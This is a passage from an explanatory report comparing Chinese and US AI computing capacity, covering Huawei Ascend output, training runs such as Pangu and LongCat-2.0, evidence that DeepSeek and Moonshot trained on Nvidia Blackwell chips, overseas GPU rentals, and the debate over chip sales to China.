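With B300s, Horinger could do about 2.7 times as much computing on the same power, which would give it almost a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power. The rest of the gap is because Horinger has less equipment. It already uses about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, more than all the chips Huawei will make this year combined.

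Epoch expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026, when a fourth building opens, and 141,000 in early 2028. The 2028 increase depends on a building for Ascend 950s that would add 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100 equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. That is fewer per megawatt than the chips already there provide, though this measure leaves out the 950s' 4-bit speed.

### Will Chinese output catch up?

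Epoch expects the gap to last until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Memory would no longer be the only problem by then. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 to 9 times.

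*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, in which Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. A 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to about half of Nvidia's output this year, so Nvidia would have to grow almost eightfold by 2027 for the claim to hold. The claim is nearly right only for chips with Chinese HBM, whose combined computing power is about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's.

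Morgan Stanley is more optimistic about Chinese chips. 杨 reports in *GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？* that the bank expects Chinese suppliers to meet about 70% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, as SMIC and others add advanced capacity. This forecast conflicts with Epoch's less than it seems to, because it measures China's share of its own market. The bank expects that market to be worth $91 billion, so 70% would be about $64 billion, against a world market for AI semiconductors of $753 billion. China could supply most of its own chips and still have far less computing power than the US.

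Forecasters disagree mainly about what happens after 2030. A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expected China to remain well behind in 2027 but gave it a serious chance of overtaking the US after 2030. By then, China might have its own EUV machines, and electricity shortages might slow US data centre construction. Epoch also thinks Huawei could eventually catch up, but considers it unlikely by 2030.

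Huawei plans to increase transistor density without EUV by stacking two processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031, starting with phone chips in 2026 and adding an Ascend chip in 2030. The difficulty is again yield. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks do. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies (about the largest a factory can print) would work, and about 1% of stacks would, before any bonding failures. Huawei could improve these odds by using smaller dies or testing them before stacking. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies two years before Huawei's Ascend chip.

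Memory production will be an earlier sign of who is right. In a scenario that Epoch calls optimistic, Chinese memory makers use 600,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2030, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but still less than Nvidia is shipping this year.

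## Where do Chinese companies still rely on US GPUs?

Chinese companies still rely on US GPUs mainly to train their best models. Huawei and the delivery company Meituan have each trained a very large model on Chinese chips. But the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 contain numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which need a US licence for export to China. Chinese companies also use Nvidia hardware to fill gaps in inference. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, and several rent Nvidia data-centre chips abroad.

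### Why training is harder to move than inference

In each step of training, the chips process different parts of a batch of text, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results. No chip can start the next step until the results are combined, so one slow chip delays all the others. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, notes that a single slow server stalls the entire job. The cluster's operators kept three of their 63 servers as spares.

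Immature hardware makes this worse. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a 75-day training run on 2,048 accelerators of a new type, which may not be Chinese. Two slow spots in the cluster limited its speed to 85% of the peak. Fixing them raised it to 98%.

Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a server with 16 chips would have a failure about every four months, but a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27 a day. An inference service can send requests to other servers while engineers repair the broken one. In training, a failure usually stops the whole job, and the chips have to redo all the work since the model was last saved.

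Ascend chips have had such faults even in inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes a system of 16 Ascend 910 cards that ran two large models correctly only after engineers patched the source code in 12 places and switched off several features that would have made it faster. The engineers also needed extra software to cope with recurring hardware faults.

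Numerical errors also do more damage in training than in inference, where an error spoils one answer, because they change the parameters and affect every later step. In SIGMA's case, engineers noticed after 6,000 steps that the average size of the experts' parameters was changing abnormally. The model would have collapsed at around 30,000 steps, and a team that noticed only then would have lost weeks of work.

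### Pangu Ultra MoE and LongCat-2.0

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gave the first detailed account of training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on Chinese chips. Huawei trained the model, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model's own calculations used 30.0% of the chips' theoretical computing speed, up from 18.9% in Huawei's first version, which ran on about 4,000 chips.

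The engineers began by choosing a model that suited the hardware. They simulated around 10,000 designs on the older Ascend 910B and picked one with 61 layers. It trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with 66. They then worked on three bottlenecks:

- **Communication.** The engineers split each exchange of tokens into two stages, one between servers and one inside them, and ran both during calculations.
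- **Memory.** In training, a chip has to keep many intermediate results until it has calculated the corrections. The engineers moved some of these to the servers' ordinary memory and recalculated others when the chip needed them.
- **Uneven work.** Some experts receive far more tokens than others, so the software predicted the load and moved experts between chips.

Pangu's design is close to V3's, which allows a rough comparison of the chips. The Ascend cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take

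14.8 trillion ÷ 1.46 million ≈ 10.1 million seconds ≈ 117 days

DeepSeek needed about 57 days with 2,048 H800s, or 116,000 chip-days. Huawei's cluster would use about 700,000 chip-days, about six times as many. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers, which the older Ascend chips don't support in the same format.

Meituan went much further in 2026 with LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) described it as the largest Chinese model trained on domestic chips when it came out on 30 June. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a failed run. The card describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods".

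杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. The chips were probably Ascends, since 杨 also writes that Meituan's engineers improved error handling in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. 杨 says the engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilization by a factor of 1.5, but gives no baseline for either figure.

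*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) tested whether Meituan's account is plausible. Meituan disclosed that each chip had less memory than the H800's 80 GB, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the 910B or something similar. The paper estimated that the final run would take about 33 days, assuming the same 30% utilization as Pangu.

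Meituan's reported speed agrees with this. 杨 gives more than 1 trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion would take at most 35 days. The speed per chip is

1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 230 tokens per second

Pangu's chips managed about 240. Two companies with different models thus report nearly the same speed per chip, which makes both accounts more credible.

Some outside evidence also fits Meituan's account. Unemployment Labs examined the published parameters of many Chinese models and found no trace of Nvidia hardware in LongCat-2.0, though the lack of a trace is weaker evidence than a match would be.

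LongCat-2.0 is not among the best models, however. Meituan reports a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 58.6. But Tech Buzz China and Cunningham write that third-party tests place LongCat-2.0 closer to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

Nvidia's GB300 is an estimated eight to ten times as fast as an Ascend 910C or 950DT in training, and about three times as fast as a 950DT in inference. Training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days, but might take five days on the same number of GB300s. Epoch AI estimates this year's production at 320,000 950DTs, so one such cluster would use about a sixth of them. The final training run may also account for only a fifth of a developer's total computing, because engineers first have to test designs and train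 smaller models.

### Post-training on Ascend

Developers divide training into pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Post-training usually needs much less computing power. Some announcements about training on Ascend are only about post-training.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that a group including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in June 2026, adjusting all of the model's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The information came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government.

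*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper that appears to come from the same project, gives figures for the smaller V4 Flash. The researchers trained it for 800 steps on 128 Ascend 910Cs without a numerical failure. Each step used 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens:

800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 840 million tokens

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many as the test used. The test shows that the software for adjusting parameters works on Ascend, but it is weak evidence that a much larger cluster could run for two months.

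### DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend and the chips behind V4

DeepSeek had difficulty with pre-training on Ascend. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that it couldn't complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. The company went back to Nvidia's GPUs for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the problems delayed the model. DeepSeek has not published its own account. Huawei had released the Pangu paper three months earlier, but its success with a model designed for its own hardware evidently did not transfer easily to DeepSeek's model.

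According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Reuters reported after V4's release in April 2026 that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the model's training, but it is not known for which stage. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors, in the leaked transcript of their meeting, that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this enough for DeepSeek's inference at the time and much of its post-training, but they found no proof that it pre-trained V4 on them.

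The best evidence suggests that Chinese companies still use Nvidia GPUs for pre-training. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell GPUs, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The official offered no technical evidence, but Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided some in November.

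Unemployment Labs' method relies on how training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. A GPU's cores generate these numbers in parallel, so the pattern depends on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for one that reproduced them.

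V4 Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, the number in Nvidia's B200 and B300. V4 Pro matched a chip with 152 cores, the number in the GB200 and GB300. In a search of this size, the best chance match should reach about 8 standard deviations, while the main evidence for the six Blackwell models in the report ranges from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

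The match identifies only the chip that created the initial numbers. DeepSeek could in theory have created them on a Blackwell GPU and then trained the model on something else, although developers normally do both on the same cluster. The analysis also doesn't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek accessed them, or whether anyone broke export rules.

Unemployment Labs estimates that V4 Pro's training needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months. The total of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations from DeepSeek's own figures gives a similar result. With 2,250 GPUs at a 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second and 35% utilization, the run would take

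9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,250 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 5.5 million seconds ≈ 63 days

At roughly $70,000 per GPU, such a cluster would cost about $160 million. A company can acquire or rent that many chips far more easily than the tens of thousands it needs to serve a popular model.

There is no good public evidence that DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, and the model is not one of the six that matched Blackwell. DeepSeek plans to train its next generation on Ascend, according to a Chinese newspaper report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The report cites unnamed industry sources and describes Ascend's role so far as mainly inference.

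Other companies disclose even less. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that Z.ai was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Ascend. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) points out that the developers of three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters (Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max) have never advertised them as trained on Chinese chips. They would have had good commercial and political reasons to do so.

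### Existing stocks and legal purchases

Chinese companies still have many Nvidia GPUs from earlier years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about 1 million were legally delivered to China in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. More than 90% of the 130 language models in Epoch's sample from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

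These older chips remain useful. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could analyse from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and the more recently approved H200. The method can't distinguish between the two.

A more recent figure of 1 million GPUs refers to different hardware. On 13 October 2026, Tom's Hardware summarised a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs, which Nvidia doesn't design for AI data centres. *딥시크 4시간 50분 먹통…중국 AI 칩 수요 500만 개* (송, 2026) specifies that the figure covers purchases in 2026 up to that point, a period of about nine and a half months.

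Most of these cards are slower than an Ascend 910C in most respects, and a million of them add much less computing power than a million H200s would. They help mainly with inference, such as processing prompts. They are poorly suited to training large models because they lack the fast links of data-centre GPUs.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Total Chinese orders exceed 6 million. These orders are separate from the million cards already bought, since commercial deliveries begin in the first quarter of 2027.

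Most of the orders will go unfilled. Nvidia can make at most 3 million of the cards in 2027 for the whole world, and one of Stan's sources expected buyers to get 5 to 10% of what they had asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later gave a much lower share. At the same price per card, the two reports imply:

5 to 10% of 3 million cards = 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies

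1% of $70 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 61,000 cards for all of China

US rules allow these sales, but Nvidia's production limits them. Two of Stan's sources expect Nvidia to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity for its Rubin data-centre GPUs.

### Data centres abroad and smuggling

Chinese companies can get much faster chips by renting them outside China. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres from the US company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking long-term leases, 송 reports. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance are being installed in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is at least 14 times as many chips as V4 Pro's training probably needed.

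Internal records from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, give an idea of how such deals work. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The records for March 2025 list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, with refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for computing equipment under a supply deal that runs to March 2028. Another agreement, for $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. That would be about 10,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs if the figure refers to 8-bit calculations, or about 20,000 if it refers to 16-bit.

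The $13.3 billion overstates actual business because it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. The records also don't show that any hardware reached China or who used the computing power. On 23 November the US government put Apex and Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Alibaba has denied that Apex diverted chips illegally.

Rental works particularly well for training because a training cluster, unlike a chatbot's servers, doesn't need to be reasonably close to users. After training, the developer only needs to copy the parameters. The experts that make up most of V4 Pro fit into about 0.8 terabytes, so a company could train a model on Blackwell GPUs in Malaysia and run it on Ascend chips in China.

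Renting GPUs from foreign cloud providers relieves the shortage, but a Chinese company that does so still needs Nvidia's chips and usually CUDA, and the US government can cut off its supplier. The November rule on remote access now requires exporters to get a licence for many of the chips that these providers' data centres need. Nvidia has reportedly added its own requirement that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Chinese companies also can't stockpile rented GPUs as they can the ones they own, because they lose access when the contract ends. The rent doesn't fund better Chinese chips or software either.

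Smuggled chips are harder to count. In one of the best-documented cases, a Texas company and its owner exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and other prohibited destinations. The US Department of Justice announced their guilty pleas in December 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 5,000 GPUs, enough to train a model like V3 but far fewer than the 100,000 in Tencent's lease.

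A company can use both smuggled and rented GPUs. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Unemployment Labs' analysis supports the claim that Moonshot had Blackwell access, since Kimi K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, but it can't show whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips.

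### Do chip sales delay China's independence or strengthen its AI?

People who favour selling Nvidia chips to China argue that restrictions force Chinese companies to build alternatives. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the US controls as a catalyst for China's chip industry. DeepSeek's work for Huawei is the best example. If DeepSeek had unlimited access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it would have had much less reason to write its fastest code for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

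Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that they prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. Stan reports that in 2025 they showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card similar to the RTX Pro 5500, because they hoped the US would allow more powerful chips. They placed their huge orders for the RTX Pro 5500 after that hope had faded.

Opponents of US GPU sales to China can point to two Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of November, matches the GB200 or GB300, while LongCat-2.0 is further behind. Nvidia's lead is also largest in training, where Chinese companies have the fewest alternatives.

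The H200s waiting in Hong Kong show how much sales could add. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 chips there have the computing power of 600,000 H100s:

600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 68% of Huawei's entire output in 2026

If Beijing let the H200s in, Chinese companies would quickly gain about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year.

Whether Nvidia sales strengthen Chinese AI or delay its independence from US chips depends largely on whether those chips replace Chinese ones or add to the supply. At present they mostly add to it. Chinese chipmakers can sell nearly everything they make, so more H200s would take few sales from Huawei. Beijing also wants companies to use domestic chips for inference whatever the US allows, which would keep much of the pressure to improve Huawei's software. For the next year or two, the view that sales strengthen Chinese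 AI is therefore better supported.

The argument for selling Nvidia GPUs to China becomes stronger if Chinese chip output catches up with demand, because Nvidia and Huawei would then compete for the same orders. It is also stronger for training than for inference, because officials have been willing to approve H200s for training, and a company that can train on them has little reason to risk the difficulties DeepSeek had with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

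### Hardware by company

For most leading developers, there is better evidence about training than about inference, because a model's published parameters can contain traces of the chip on which training began but not of the chips that later run the model. ByteDance and Baidu are exceptions, because there is evidence of which chips they buy or make but not of which ones trained their main models. There is clearer evidence of the chips Z.ai plans to use than of those running its current service. According to 송, it is building a data centre with more than 100,000 Huawei chips.

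In the table, a blank means that there is no good public evidence. "Matches" refers to Unemployment Labs' analysis.

| Company | Training hardware | Inference hardware | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: Nvidia H800. V4: matches Nvidia Blackwell. V4.1: | Huawei Ascend 950 and Nvidia GPUs | Strong for V3 and inference, both disclosed by DeepSeek; good but indirect for V4 |
| Alibaba | Newest Qwen model analysed matches Nvidia Hopper | Its own Zhenwu chips for some cloud customers; Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 on order | Good but indirect for training; company statements and press reports for inference |
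| ByteDance | | Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 on order; large purchases from Cambricon, use not specified | Weak: press reports about purchases |
| Tencent | Newest model analysed matches Nvidia Hopper | Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 on order; large purchases from Enflame, use not specified | Good but indirect for training; weak for inference |
| Baidu | | Its own Kunlun chips for search and other services | Company statements; a Kunlun cluster can train large models, but Baidu hasn't said that it trained Ernie 5.0 |
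| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: match Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | | Good but indirect, and consistent with US government claims |
| Z.ai | Newest GLM model analysed matches Nvidia Hopper; at least one other model used Huawei Ascend | | Good but indirect for Hopper; disclosed by Z.ai for Ascend |
| MiniMax | M3: matches Nvidia B200 or B300. M4: | M4: optimised for Huawei Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 | Good but indirect for M3; company's own tests for M4 |
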